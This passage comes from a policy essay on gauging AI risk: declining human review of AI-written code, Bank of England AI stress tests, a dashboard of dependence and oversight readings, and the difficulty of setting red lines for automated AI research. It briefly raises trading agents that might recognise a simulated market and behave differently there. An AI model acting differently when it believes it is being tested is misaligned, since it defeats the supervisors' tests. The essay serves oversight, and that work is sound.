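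The case for audits rests partly on evidence that people are paying less attention. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who said that on some days, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar software library understood it less well than those who worked without AI, and saved little time on average.

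For broader evidence, they analysed public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, comparing early 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end, and at least 17% of pull requests showed signs of AI use. They excluded 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, apparently with automated tools, and examined them separately.

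| | Early 2024 | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests without detected AI use that a person reviewed | About 80% | About 80% |
| Pull requests from the high-volume accounts that a person reviewed | About 50% | Below 30% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, no detected AI use | 100 (index) | 46 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, AI use | 100 (index, all ordinary pull requests) | 36 |

People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8 percentage points. That gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so a few prolific contributors, rather than AI, may account for it. The fall in the share of changes reviewed at the high-volume accounts is also smaller, to a median of about 40%, when the comparison uses the same active projects throughout.

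The drop in comments per line is the most striking result, but here too the total matters as well as the rate. If contributors submit 2.8 times as much code and each line gets 46% as many comments, reviewers are writing about 1.3 times as many comments in total. This calculation is rough because it multiplies a typical contributor's growth by an average over all projects. It suggests that reviewers have far more to read, not that they have become lazy. Comments are also an imperfect sign of attention, since a reviewer may read carefully and say nothing, or discuss the code elsewhere. Private AI companies may also work differently from public projects.

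### Rehearsing an AI failure

The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) called on the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, so that financial firms would be ready for AI-driven market shocks. The committee of MPs also accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach.

Deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected that description in April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), she agreed that stress tests were valuable and wrote that the Bank was analysing AI scenarios to inform its wider tests. It was also adding AI to cyber and operational tests, and working with other countries on simulations to find out when trading agents might all move in the same direction. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, had found no sign that firms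 were using advanced AI in ways that posed systemic risk, but it warned that this could change quickly.

In October the Bank of England was considering a test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that in November the Bank confirmed its 2027 operational resilience test would include threats from advanced AI. That test covers only part of what the committee asked for, because it concerns cyberattacks and the disruption they cause. The Bank has separately warned that AI agents reacting to similar information could make markets more volatile, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

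A fuller test could start with the sudden loss of a widely used model. This has already happened on a smaller scale, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models for part of June 2026. Suppose three banks each send 20 million payments a day to the same model to check for fraud, and each plans to switch to the same rival supplier, which can take on 25 million more checks a day. Each plan would work if only one bank needed it, but together the banks need 60 million checks a day. They would have to delay 35 million payments a day or let them through unchecked.

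Supervisors would discover the shortage only by comparing the banks' answers, as the Bank of England did when it found that funds were counting on loans that banks would not make. In a second round, the supervisors would tell the banks about the shortage and ask each one what it would do instead. A bank would pass if it could restore its most important payments before the delays caused serious harm.

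Another good scenario would be a false news story that many trading agents misread in the same way. Firms may not know how their agents would react, so asking them what they would do is of limited use. Supervisors could instead run copies of the agents in a simulated market, which they can't do with human traders. But the agents might recognise the simulation and behave differently.

Nagaraj and Lee recommend *reverse stress tests* for AI, which start from a disaster and work backwards to its possible causes. For example, supervisors might suppose that half of all card payments fail for a day, and ask which combination of faults could cause that. This suits AI because nobody can list all the dangerous scenarios in advance, though it still depends on the imagination of the people doing it.

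Running any of these tests requires knowing which firms depend on which models, what their agents are allowed to do and how quickly people could take over. Firms preparing for a test would therefore have to collect much of the data that a regular measure needs. Some of that data can come only from the AI suppliers. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to bring the major AI and cloud companies under financial regulators' oversight as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. By December 2025, a year after the regulators published the final rules, the Treasury had not designated any company.

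### Does AI have anything like parts per million?

Carbon dioxide has a natural unit, but an AI agent's "action" may be one keystroke or a completed purchase. Banking has a common unit in money, which measures both losses and the capital that absorbs them. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent of capital, because no reserve can offset a leaked medical record.

This objection rules out a single score, but an indicator can use an invented unit. The defined daily dose for antibiotics is one, and it works because everyone applies the same definition. For AI, the best available option is probably a dashboard of figures like these for the hypothetical health service.

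| Reading | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals sorted by AI | 30% | 60% |
| Share of that work on the most used model | 80% | 50% |
| Days to restore sorting without AI | 1 | 5 |
| Agents' unreviewed actions per day | 0.5 million | 2 million |
| Irreversible actions among those | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Kinds of irreversible action agents may take alone | 3 | 9 |
| Planted errors caught by reviewers | 80% | 60% |

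The three readings on exposure can be combined because together they give the number of referrals a failure would delay. A failure of the most used model would have delayed 2,400 referrals last year and would delay 15,000 now, even though the work is less concentrated. The other readings have no common unit. Agents took fewer irreversible actions this year but gained permission to take more kinds of them, so an index could show either progress or decline depending on the weights. A dashboard shows both changes. To keep officials from citing only the row they like, an authority can name in advance the readings that will start an inquiry.

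Definitions will also go out of date as products change, so the service would have to apply old and new ones side by side, as climate scientists do with instruments. Suppose the health service counts 2 million unreviewed actions in a month under its old definition. A new definition, which also includes actions by agents that other agents have started, gives 3 million for the same month. If the count under the new definition is 3.3 million a year later, unreviewed actions have grown by 10%, but comparing that count with the old figure of 2 million would give growth of 65%.

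The overlap works only if the relationship between the two counts stays roughly the same. If agents start many more helpers during the year, the corrected series will no longer match the old definition, and the service would need another overlap. Running both counts also costs more, so organisations tend to drop the old one too soon.

### Sudden jumps and badly drawn lines

A more serious worry is that danger may arrive too suddenly for any trend to show it. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could automate almost all of a company's research while one human task, such as choosing what to work on, still limited the overall pace. Suppose a project has ten stages that each take a person one day, and AI can do each stage in a hundredth of a day. With nine stages automated, the project takes 1.09 days, about nine times as fast as before. Automating the last stage cuts it to 0.1 days, or 100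 times as fast. The share of automated stages rises only from 90% to 100%, so a chart of that share would give little sign of the jump in speed.

Dashboards can't solve this problem, but they can help by recording which tasks people still do and whether AI is getting better at them. Tests of AI's abilities may also give some warning before a company uses a new ability. Some measurements are useful even if nobody can predict the jump. Supervisors could not have known when Silicon Valley Bank would face a run, but they could see how many of its deposits were uninsured. Permissions and recovery times likewise affect how much damage a sudden change could do.

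Some researchers doubt that anyone can draw a useful red line even with good data. Bodkin and colleagues describe a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. The researchers were sceptical about red lines for it, and one said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

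The survey is small, but the problem is real. Silicon Valley Bank stayed well on the safe side of a precise threshold that ignored most of its losses. A company barred from letting AI lead more than half of its research could comply by keeping a person nominally in charge of every project. Vague thresholds are harder to game, but it is also harder to agree on whether they have been crossed. Anthropic's policy refers to "dramatic acceleration", and people who have studied the evidence disagree about whether the company has reached it.

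Crossing a threshold should first lead to something like an outside investigation or a comprehension audit, because a false alarm matters less when the response is mild. Companies would then have less reason to fight over how the threshold is defined. Supervisors would also need the power to act before a reading crosses the threshold, since a company can stay below it while the risk grows. Supervisors who do nothing after a reading crosses it should have to explain why in public.
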